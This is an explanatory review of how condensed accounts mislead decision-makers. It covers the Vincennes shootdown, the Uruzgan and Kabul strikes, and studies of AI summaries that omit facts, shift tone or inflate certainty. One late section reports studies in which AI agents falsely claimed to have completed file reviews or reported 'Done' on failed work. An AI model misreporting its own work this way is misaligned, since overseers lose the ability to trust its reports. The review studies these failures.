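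The evidence is clearer about what happened to the reports after someone had made them. Rogers's air-defence adviser did not check the altitude shown on his console. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable. He told Rogers as fact that the aircraft was descending. His error combined deference to a trusted colleague with what Crist called a preconceived view of the threat. Whatever the coordinator saw, the adviser could have made this error without misreading anything on a screen.

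### Screens, stress and the chain of command

The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small console display and compare it with an earlier reading. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported before the official release that blame had fallen on the operators rather than on Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system. Fogarty found that Aegis worked as designed, but he and Crowe both recommended changes to how it displayed altitude, and the Navy later paid for research into better displays for such decisions.

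The crew was also under physical strain. One of the ship's two large guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. Books and loose equipment fell from desks, and the lights in the large displays flickered. Fogarty wrote that stress and fixation on one task may have played a major role. This is consistent with an explanation based on expectation, because a person under stress may check less and so leave a mistaken expectation unchallenged.

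Rogers had also reorganised the watch for the Gulf. His adviser had to direct air defence for both the ship and the wider force while also handling radio communication with headquarters. The post that normally coordinated the ship's air defence had become little more than a console operator's job, and an inexperienced officer held it. Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator saw this officer as a weak leader and stepped in to lead. A second person with the standing to question the altitude reports might have stopped them, even if the tactical information coordinator had made the same mistake.

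The errors' effect on the outcome is uncertain. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's combat system. Fogarty's statement is the most relevant in the inquiry to the question of summaries because it compares the spoken account with the readings it replaced, but it is still a judgement about what might have happened.

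### The other ship

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and heard it called an F-14. Two of its crew recognised the aircraft as a "Haj flight", their name for the regular airliner. They said they told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. The captain, David Carlson, pointed his missile radar at the aircraft. According to Cox, a warplane with a radar warning receiver would probably have reacted, but this aircraft did not.

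Cox writes that Carlson concluded the aircraft was an airliner. Fogarty, summarizing Carlson's evidence, is more guarded and writes that Carlson judged the aircraft not to be a threat because of how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of emissions, and past experience. The second reason makes sense only if Carlson had not ruled out an F-14.

The case of the Sides shows that not everyone who heard the label saw an attack. But the comparison is of limited use for isolating the effect of expectation on the Vincennes, because the Sides was not exchanging fire with gunboats and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Carlson did not pass his doubts on to Rogers because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had the better picture. This resembles automation bias, although he was trusting another ship's equipment.

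### The first report to Washington, and the inquiry's own limits

The closest thing to a written situation summary in the Vincennes case was a message from the ship after the shootdown, which headquarters forwarded. It reported that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the plane was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, and diving. Since 445 knots is 512 miles an hour, his figures probably came from the ship's reports. The tapes that contradicted those reports did not reach the laboratory for analysis until 6 July.

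Fogarty was director of policy and plans at Central Command, under Crist, so he was investigating an operation of his own command. The public version of his report left out the finding that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the gun battle. Crowe had said publicly that the ship was in international waters, and Cox writes that Crowe later admitted this was wrong. Cox also reports that some other commanders thought Rogers's aggressiveness had created the danger. If they were right, it matters more why the ship was fighting gunboats beneath an air route at all, which a theory about seven minutes of misperception can't explain.

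Nobody was disciplined, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci even had one officer's letter of censure withdrawn. The psychological explanation suited the Navy because an unconscious distortion under stress is easier to forgive than a reckless decision. The explanation could still be true, but the Navy's interest in it is a reason to examine it closely.

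### Uruzgan, 2010: the children who dropped out of the description

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. They included students returning to university, shopkeepers going to buy stock, and people on their way to medical appointments, according to geographer Derek Gregory's essay *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, published on Geographical Imaginations.

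A drone crew in Nevada watched the convoy on video, along with analysts at other bases, and described it to the people supporting the ground commander. American and Afghan troops were operating about seven miles from the convoy. The crew had some reason to expect an attack, because intercepted communications described insurgents massing against the troops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). But someone also spotted two children near the vehicles, and the crew still led the ground commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes the report by Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated and concluded that information suggesting anything other than an attacking force was "ignored or downplayed".

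In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Gregory traces how the crew's words for the men changed as they watched, from "individuals", "passengers" and "guys" to "MAMs", short for military-age males. Each term could accurately describe most of the men in the vehicles, but "MAMs" classifies them by their fitness to fight. When the infrared camera showed a cold patch on each man's chest, the pilot said that people in the area wrapped things in their clothes so that observers could not identify the items. In Gregory's reading, the crew took their failure to see weapons as a sign that the men were hiding them. As with the guidance about suicide attacks in the Gulf, seeing no sign of a threat no longer counted as evidence against one.

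People other than the drone crew were also at fault. McHale found that poorly functioning command posts failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis he needed (Southeast Missourian, *US drone crew blamed for missile strike that killed 23 Afghan civilians*). A better-run command post might have asked what had become of the children. The US Air Force (2010) also listed problems with experience and decision-making on the ground and in the air.

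The Uruzgan case is closer to the problem of a selective summary than the Vincennes case is. If the account that reached the ground commander did not mention children, he could reason well from it, without misperceiving the video, and still wrongly order the strike. An omission can therefore cause harm without changing how the reader sees later evidence, because the reader acts on the account.

### Kabul, 2021: a diagnosis with little public evidence

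On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, an American drone strike on a white Toyota Corolla in the city killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Intelligence reports had led the strike team to look for a white Corolla, and the team followed this one for about eight hours. They believed its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing another bombing.

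Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed a combination of execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but he said someone watching in real time could easily have missed the child. He recommended that strike teams include people whose job is to question the team's conclusions.

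In this case, confirmation bias could mean that the team watched the car because it matched the reports and did not look as hard for other explanations. It could also mean that they misinterpreted ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. The Air Force classified the full review, so the public knows that it found confirmation bias but has little of the evidence needed to tell these possibilities apart.

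### Which links have evidence behind them

| Link | Vincennes | Uruzgan | Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source material becomes an account | Documented: a stray signal became an "F-14" label | Documented: the children disappeared from the account | Partly documented: reports pointed to a white Corolla, but their wording is not public |
| The account creates an expectation | Testimony supports this, but earlier warnings and the gun battle also contributed | Documented for the ground commander, with intercepts contributing | Likely, though the recent bombing also contributed |
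| The expectation changes what someone notices | Inferred from the altitude reports, with simpler explanations still possible | The drone crew's recorded remarks suggest it; no evidence for the commander | General Said's conclusion, with most of the evidence classified |
| Changed perception alters an action | Crist and Crowe disagree | The false account led to the strike, but the commander's perception need not have changed | Plausible, but no public comparison shows what the team would otherwise have done |

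In all three cases, the evidence is weakest for the third link, on which the idea of seeing what one expects depends. An inquiry can recover a recording of what an instrument showed and a transcript of what people said, but it has to infer what they saw. Even with the Vincennes's unusually good tapes, Fogarty's analysts could not extract data from the large-screen display system or determine what Rogers, his air-defence adviser or the officer directing the ship's weapons had done at their consoles.

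### What an inquiry into a disaster can prove

Investigators start with a disaster and work backwards, which makes it hard to learn how often an expectation causes one. Suppose crews form a firm early view in nine incidents out of ten, whatever the outcome. Investigators would then find a firm early view in about nine disasters out of ten, even if it had caused none of them. To learn whether firm early views are dangerous, they would also have to check how often crews formed them in incidents that ended safely.

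According to Fogarty's report, ships in the task force challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial aircraft. A crew that expected a challenged aircraft to be military would usually have been right. But the report does not compare tapes with testimony for those encounters, so we do not know how often crews misremembered an altitude or a code when the error had no consequences. If such errors were common, their presence on 3 July would be weaker evidence about the cause of the shootdown.

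At least one of the safe encounters involved a mistake. On 8 June the USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai, and the pilot turned as instructed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft. The attack on the Stark showed the opposite danger, that a crew may fail to recognise an attacker. Investigators might therefore recommend that crews become more suspicious or less, depending on whether they studied only the Stark or only the Vincennes.

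Hindsight also affects how investigators interpret what they find. Once we know that Flight 655 was an airliner, the climb, the civilian code and the officer's shout of "possible COMAIR" look like the facts that mattered, and the rest seems irrelevant. Rogers had all of this information at once, including a warning of a holiday attack and a patrol plane that seemed well placed to guide an attacker. If the aircraft had been an F-14, few people would have asked a psychiatrist why the coordinator got the altitude wrong. The medical advisers knew it was an airliner, and investigators can apply the label "scenario fulfilment" to almost any belief once they know it was wrong.

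But hindsight does not undermine the comparison with the tapes, because the recorded altitude was rising whether or not anyone later learned that the aircraft was an airliner. Inquiries can therefore show that an account differed from its source, and often that people acted on the account without checking it. They are much weaker evidence that the account caused the misperception, and they can't establish how often this happens.

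### What carries over to AI summaries

With the F-14 tag, the Uruzgan convoy and the white Corolla, a short description came between the readings and the person who decided. It had lost a qualification or a fact by the time it reached that person, who acted on it although someone else could see better evidence. No AI wrote these descriptions, but an AI-written summary can come between the readings and the decision in the same way.

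The causes of these errors apply less well to AI summaries. A language model does not get tired or frightened, or shout in a crowded control room. It may lose facts for other reasons, at rates that can't be estimated from these inquiries. Rogers's adviser believed the altitude reports because he knew and trusted the people making them, and an operator may trust software either more or less than he trusted them. Most operators also have more than three minutes and 40 seconds. A nurse or security analyst with time to open the original record may find the mistake if something prompts them to look.

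## What do AI summaries leave out or change?

Researchers who study AI summaries have an advantage over accident investigators, because they can set each summary beside its source and count what went missing. An invented ward log shows how a loss can happen. Nurses wrote these entries two days after a patient's right hip replacement:

1. 06:00 Slept well. Pulse 74.
2. 08:00 Ate breakfast. Pain 2 out of 10.
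3. 09:30 Walked to the bathroom with a frame.
4. 11:00 Wound clean and dry.
5. 12:30 Ate lunch. Pulse 76.
6. 14:00 Left calf sore, maybe a bit swollen. Could be a clot. Doctor to look.
7. 15:30 Walked along the corridor with the physiotherapist.
8. 17:00 Pain 2 out of 10. Usual tablets.
9. 19:00 Family visited. In good spirits.
10. 21:00 Pulse 75. Settled for the night.

Nine entries fit a normal recovery. The sixth, about the patient's calf, does not, because it could be a sign of a clot in the leg, which can travel to the lungs and kill. A summary for the night nurse might read, "Recovering well after hip replacement. Eating, walking with a frame, pain controlled, wound clean." All of that is true, but it leaves out the entry about the calf.

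The need to keep the summary short could by itself explain why it leaves out the sore calf. One sentence about a good recovery covers nine entries, while the calf needs its own sentence. The entry is also in the middle of the log, and summaries tend to follow the opening of a document more closely. If the summary does mention the calf, the wording may change. "Could be a clot" might become "has a clot", which overstates the evidence, or the summary might say only "left calf sore", which gives the night nurse little reason to act.

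The next summary may draw on this one instead of the log. Suppose each summary has an 80% chance of mentioning the calf when its source does. The chance that the third summary in a row still mentions it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If one summary leaves the calf out, later ones can include it only if they draw on the log again.

The summary also depends on what the nurse asks. "How is the recovery going?" is likely to get an answer about walking and eating, while "Is there anything a doctor should look at tonight?" would probably get one that mentions the calf first.

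A current model given only these ten lines would probably keep the calf, but real records are much longer. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) studied omissions using records of hospital admissions that averaged about 580 sentences each. In long documents, models capture rare facts less well. *Gavel* (2026) reports that five leading models, when summarising legal cases, did worst on rare items such as settlement terms, which appeared in only 8 of 100 cases. When a model worked through the documents in chunks and filled in a checklist, recall (the share of the relevant facts it captured) rose by 28.2 points, a relative gain of 60%, which implies that the ordinary summaries had captured a little under half. But a checklist has to name the items to look for, and nobody can list every possible anomaly in advance.

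### Changes in tone and emphasis

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured how often summaries change the tone of a source or lean on its opening. They took 1,000 broadcast interviews from MediaSum, a collection of NPR and CNN transcripts, and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Four models summarised them: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The share of summaries whose label differed from the source's is

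F = (1/n) Σ I(cᵢ ≠ sᵢ)

where n is the number of documents, cᵢ is the label of source i and sᵢ is the label of its summary. I equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

To measure emphasis, they cut each source into three equal parts. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning, scored how similar the summary was to each part. The share of summaries that over-weight the beginning is

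P = (1/n) Σ I(bᵢ > mᵢ + 0.05)

where bᵢ is the summary's similarity to the beginning and mᵢ its similarity to the middle. A summary that scores 0.86 for the beginning and 0.80 for the middle counts as over-weighting the beginning, but one that scores 0.86 and 0.82 does not. The end of the document does not enter the formula.

Averaged over the four models and both datasets, F was 21.86% and P was 5.94%. Most changes of tone were to or from neutral. The tone of interviews changed from neutral to negative or the reverse, while the tone of reviews most often changed from positive to neutral. No model changed the tone from positive to negative, or from negative to positive, in more than 2.2% of its summaries.

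These figures are weak evidence about current systems, because the models were all small or old. Sentiment is also a poor proxy for what an operator needs to know. The ward log and its summary might both count as positive, so F would not detect that the summary leaves out the calf. F can also penalise a good summary. In one example, a reviewer praises a tablet, lists its faults and decides to return it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary counts as a change from neutral to negative, although it arguably gives the reviewer's verdict correctly. P can also penalise a good summary, because interviews often open by introducing their topic, and a good summary should resemble that introduction.

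Alessa and colleagues tried 18 mitigations, some of them for a separate test in which models fact-checked news. These are the main results for summaries of Amazon reviews by Llama 3 8B:

| Mitigation | Average similarity to the three parts | Over-weights the beginning (P) | Changes the label (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 7.0% | 14.5% |
| Summarise each third separately, then join the results | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
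| Adjust the randomness to keep the text evenly unpredictable | 0.902 | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 0.891 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Make negative words less likely | 0.858 | 18.4% | 13.6% |
| Tell the model to be unbiased and omit nothing | 0.889 | 22.9% | 15.2% |

All five methods brought the summaries closer to the source as a whole but also made them over-weight its beginning even more. The best improvement in tone was 0.9 points, or nine reviews in a thousand, which could be chance. It came from suppressing negative words, which would be a bad idea on a hospital ward, where words like "sore" and "swollen" may matter most.

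### Summaries that change a decision

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, used newer models and a measure closer to an operator's work. GPT-5.4 mini summarised 300 sections of quarterly reports by large American companies in about 4% of their original length. Two other models read either the full section or the summary and judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish. Judgements based on the summary and the full text differed in 31.5% of cases. When the models reread the full text, their judgement changed in 7.0% of cases, so chance explains less than a quarter of the differences. For 297 earnings calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

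The summaries mostly kept the headline results and dropped the context that qualified them. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the company reports but only 9% in the summaries. When the researchers put the missing context back into summaries that had changed the judgement, the original judgement returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of random or routine facts. The calf entry is context of this kind, because it changes how a nurse should read the good news around it.

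An instruction to keep caveats and comparisons reduced the share of judgements that changed from 31.5% to 21.2%. A more elaborate method, in which an agent checked two models' summaries against the source and chose between them, reduced it to 19.5%, which was not significantly better. Lee and colleagues also found that summaries from different models shifted judgements in different directions, so a hospital or control room that changes its supplier might change the slant of its summaries without noticing. The readers in this study were models, and a human analyst might have reacted differently to the same text.

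### From "may" to "is"

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini rated whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original, and its ratings matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical individual's did. Certainty changed in 30% to 49% of rewrites, depending on the model. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it, though Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in radiology.

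Larger models also changed the certainty of scientific findings when rewriting them as news, GPT-5.4 in 46% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 56%. Human writers' news versions changed it in 24%, but the comparison is rough because those writers had other information and aims. Telling models to preserve meaning and certainty and to add nothing reduced the average for news from 64% to 42%.

Repeated rewriting raised the certainty of more radiology sentences, from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five for Claude Haiku 4.5. For scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite. When models worked on entire radiology reports instead of single sentences, the certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences compared, although Belem and colleagues have not validated this measure as thoroughly. The rates for single sentences may therefore be higher than those in hospital summaries.

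AI summaries keep some hedges better than others. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, summaries lost much of the speakers' conversational hesitation, while formal expressions of uncertainty became relatively more prominent. A summary may be more likely to drop a nurse's "maybe a bit swollen" than a radiologist's "suggestive of".

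A summary can also apply a finding too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers or abstracts. They checked whether a summary turned a statement about the people studied into one about a whole category, put a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. For full medical articles, the odds of such a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in AI summaries as in expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

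Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies could make its summaries overgeneralize more. When simply asked to summarize 100 medical abstracts, DeepSeek produced summaries with 26 more broad conclusions than the abstracts contained. When the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies, the excess rose to 67. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same change reduced the excess from 11 to 4. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests, as a possible explanation, that models overuse sweeping statements because they rate them as more credible than they should.

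Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Putting a result in the present tense is often harmless, but it matters more on a ward, where "pulse is normal" can soon be out of date.

Advice conflicts on how much randomness to allow in a model's word choice. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions when they set the models to choose the most probable words, but Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made changes in certainty more common. A hospital can't assume that one setting will fix both problems.

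### Omissions and inventions in clinical summaries

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission is hard to find because it leaves no words in the summary to inspect. They propose changing one fact in the source and calculating whether the existing summary becomes less probable. For example, if changing "sore calf" to "sore elbow" in the ward log left "recovering well" just as likely, the summary probably did not depend on that entry.

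Clinicians who check summaries by hand generally find more omissions than inventions. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries. Of these comments, 71 were positive, 46 were about missing information, and five were about invented or wrong information. In one of the errors, the summary described a "severe" narrowing of a heart valve as "moderate". The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could process only 8,192 tokens at once, so some notes were left out of its input. In other cases, the model received the note but left the fact out of the summary.

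Inventions can be nearly as common as omissions. Of 100 emergency department summaries that GPT-4 wrote in another evaluation, 47% omitted relevant information and 42% contained inventions. The error list in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* shows that the test itself caused some of the inventions, because the model filled in details that the researchers had blacked out for privacy.

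Asgari and colleagues found much lower rates, 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for inventions, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They counted sentences instead of whole summaries, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. If each of 20 important sentences had an independent 3.45% chance of being left out, about half of all summaries would omit at least one.

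In one of the more recent counts, Lin and colleagues looked for important omissions in 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They trained a model on clinicians' summaries to predict which sentences in a record belong in a summary, then used it to find sentences that Gemini might have wrongly left out. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidates for each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten as important omissions, and both confirmed 2.84. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one of the same omissions.

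The reviewers looked at only ten candidates per summary, so they may have missed other omissions. But they may also have agreed too readily with the candidates they saw, since each came with an explanation written by a model and there were no decoys to test for this. The reviewers also often disagreed, which suggests that no summary could include everything that some clinician would want.

Human summaries leave things out too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records and gave the AI version the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. They often found that the human versions in those cases lacked detail, and one of those human versions had a significant omission.

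In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), specialists compared summaries of medical research without knowing who wrote them. Summaries by specialists scored 8.86 out of 10 for completeness, compared with 8.40 for Anthropic's Sonnet, 8.26 for GPT-4o and 7.86 for Llama 3.1. The difference between the specialists and Sonnet could be due to chance. The specialists' summaries lost the fewest points for missing important concepts, but Sonnet's lost the fewest for invented content. These specialists had experience of writing reviews, so their summaries set a higher standard than a tired nurse's end-of-shift handover.

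### Conflicting reports and the user's question

An anomaly often appears as a conflict between two reports, and a model may resolve the conflict to fit its own expectations. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, gave models invented reports from 12 laboratories, some of which had recorded increases as decreases and vice versa. Pairs of laboratories had run the same experiments, so a model could compare their results to work out which laboratories had swapped their records. The best answer satisfied 23 of 24 logical constraints, and the next best satisfied 22.

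Claude Opus 5 found the best answer in 27% of cases when the rival answer also matched what a biologist would expect. Its success rate was 79% when that biological preference was removed and 96% when the researchers stated the constraints directly. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 65% to 77% when the preference was removed, but that difference could be due to chance.

It can be rational for a model to choose the expected answer, but an operator who sees only the conclusion can't tell that the model's background knowledge determined it. If the operator shares that expectation, the summary may look like independent confirmation.

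A model can also merge conflicting accounts instead of favoring one. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of differing historical accounts, reports that standard summaries tend to make sources appear to agree when they do not. If one source gives 15,000 casualties and another 1,500, an average misrepresents both. Summaries preserved the disagreement better when the prompt included an instruction to do so.

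Instructions, including questions, can therefore influence what a summary keeps. Kahl and colleagues think that using one fixed prompt for every department contributed to the omissions in their study, because emergency physicians and family doctors need different facts. It is less clear how often an operator's ordinary question brings their expectation into a summary. Alessa and colleagues discuss the risk that a question containing a belief will produce text that reinforces that belief, but they assume this effect on users and do not measure it. To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same log with "Confirm that the patient is recovering well" and with "What is happening with this patient?", then count how often the summaries from each prompt mention the calf.

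### What AI agents report about their own work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, such as opening files and running commands. It usually finishes with a report for the person who assigned the task. This report is a situation summary of the agent's own work. Its source is a log of the agent's actions, which the person may never open.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) compared agents' reports of their work with logs of what they did. The study gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as checking software for security flaws. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% ended in a report that falsely claimed full coverage, and another 27.5% ended in a report that gave no sign of the gap. The combined share ranged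 from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage failed to report 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review left out even more, 76.8%, but their reports warned the reader. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be applied to all agent work.

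Errors are also common in everyday use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". A developer who checked only that the tests had passed and that an upload had taken place would have found nothing wrong.

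AI labs have measured the problem too. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores false claims of completion in its Claude 5 system cards, and that OpenAI lists overclaiming success among GPT-5.6's misbehaviours in coding. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier o3 model to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In the file-review test, the GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave a misleading account in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

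A report of failure may be more trustworthy than a report of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which AI agents built and improved other agents, nine reports were unsupported by the evidence, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator with time to check only some reports should start with the reports of success.

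## Does reading a summary first change how people judge the evidence?

A reader who opens the source after reading a summary may still find what the summary left out. A night nurse who reads "recovering well" and then all ten entries of the ward log has seen every recorded fact, including the sore calf. The summary then does harm only if it makes the nurse overlook that entry or give it too little weight. Researchers have tested how AI summaries influence shoppers and people searching the web, but the best evidence on doctors and police officers comes from studies of short messages written by other people.

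### Shoppers who read the summary first

Amazon shows an AI-written summary of customer reviews on many product pages. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product from its description. Some of them, chosen at random, then read the AI summary, rated the product again, read four customer reviews and gave a final rating. The others read the reviews before the summary.

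The summary and the reviews could each be favourable or unfavourable. The researchers made each unfavourable summary by reversing the judgements in Amazon's real one, so that a fast autofocus was described as slow. Each participant saw every combination, so the summary contradicted the reviews for two of the four products.

The researchers measured how far each source moved a rating in its own direction:

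D = (rating after − rating before) × v

where v is +1 for a favourable source and −1 for an unfavourable one. If an unfavourable summary lowers a rating from 4 to 2, D is 2. On average, the AI summary moved people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The researchers' statistical model gives these shifts for a product with an average previous rating:

| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
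|---|---|---|
| Favourable summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Unfavourable summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |

The summary had roughly twice as much influence when it came first, and bad news had far more influence than good. Product descriptions are written to sell, so ratings may have started high, with little room to rise. That may explain part of the gap between good and bad news.

The reviews moved people about equally whether they came first or second. People shifted towards the reviews by 0.67 points more when the two sources disagreed than when they agreed, but towards the summary by only 0.08 points more. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Wang and colleagues conclude that the source read first anchors the reader's judgement, and that only the reviews can displace an existing anchor.

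This result is partly reassuring for operators who read the source after the summary. The reviews had no less effect when they came second, which suggests that the summary did not change how people read them. But these reviews were hard to misread. One reviewer told readers in capital letters not to buy the camera, whereas a note like "left calf sore, maybe a bit swollen" is much easier to explain away. The main analysis measured how much ratings shifted after each source but did not compare the two groups' final ratings, so it does not show how much of the summary's influence was left at the end.

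Participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had moved their rating more, and in about 5% they did the reverse. Helpfulness is not quite the same as influence, because a shopper may learn more from the reviews even after the summary has largely shaped their opinion. Still, a hospital probably shouldn't rely on asking its nurses whether summaries sway them.

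The study has other limits. Real summaries are more measured than the ones it used, and they seldom contradict the reviews they are based on. The stakes were also low, since participants spent no money and a torn garbage bag is a small loss.

### A slanted summary that adds no facts

Wang and colleagues' summaries often made claims that the reviews contradicted. To test the effect of emphasis alone, researchers need a summary that contains nothing beyond its sources. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) set up such a test in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, using mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Each of 2,004 American adults saw a page on one of these topics. Each page listed 12 results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

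One group saw only the results. The other four also saw a summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the same results and was told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. All groups spent about the same time reading, so any difference between them probably came from what the summary selected and repeated.

On a six-point scale, summaries about benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable than in the group without a summary, and summaries about harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers also report partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that the difference between groups accounts for, once the other factors in the analysis are set aside:

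| | Attitude to the topic | Intention to act | Support for a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary or no summary | 5.2% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Summary at the top or in the middle | 0.4% | 0.2% (not significant) | 0.1% (not significant) |

Including a summary therefore had a modest effect, while its position had a much smaller one, and only on attitudes. But position on a page is a weak test of reading order, because someone may look at a prominent box in the middle before the results above it. Participants also did not have to read any of the results, so some may have based their view on the summary alone.

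The summary repeated claims already on the page. Repetition may have made those claims seem truer, as in experiments on the illusory truth effect, or readers may have counted one claim as two pieces of evidence. Xu and colleagues suggest that people used the summary as a mental shortcut, but their experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic and on those who trusted AI more. An experienced nurse might therefore be harder to sway than a member of the public. But even an expert starts a shift knowing nothing about a newly admitted patient, so a summary might still influence how they judge that patient's condition.

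The slant in this experiment was deliberate, and a hospital would be unlikely to ask for a summary of only good news. In another experiment, Karell and Davidson studied 1,912 people who read AI-written summaries of history. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that such summaries can subtly shift opinions even when their facts are accurate and the question behind them was neutral.

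### Two summaries of the same discussion

A summary can also make opinion seem more evenly divided than it is. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, tested two kinds of summary with 144 people who read simulated online discussions. One described the main arguments in prose, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. The percentages moved readers towards the majority view more than the comments alone did. The prose summaries made polarised discussions seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less.

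Summaries of the same reports could mislead an operator in either of these ways. Suppose nine smoke detectors in a building are silent and one has gone off. "Some detectors report smoke while others do not" makes the evidence sound evenly split. "90% of detectors report no smoke" is more exact, but it could lead the operator to side with the majority even though the single alarm may be the one near the fire. A reader may want to know how many people take each side in a debate, but an anomaly nearly always appears in only a minority of the reports.

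Govers and colleagues' results may not apply to control rooms. *Narratives and Perspectives*, CHI 2026 map's review of the experiment, notes that GPT-4.5 wrote the discussions, the researchers fixed the reading time, and all the participants were in the United States.

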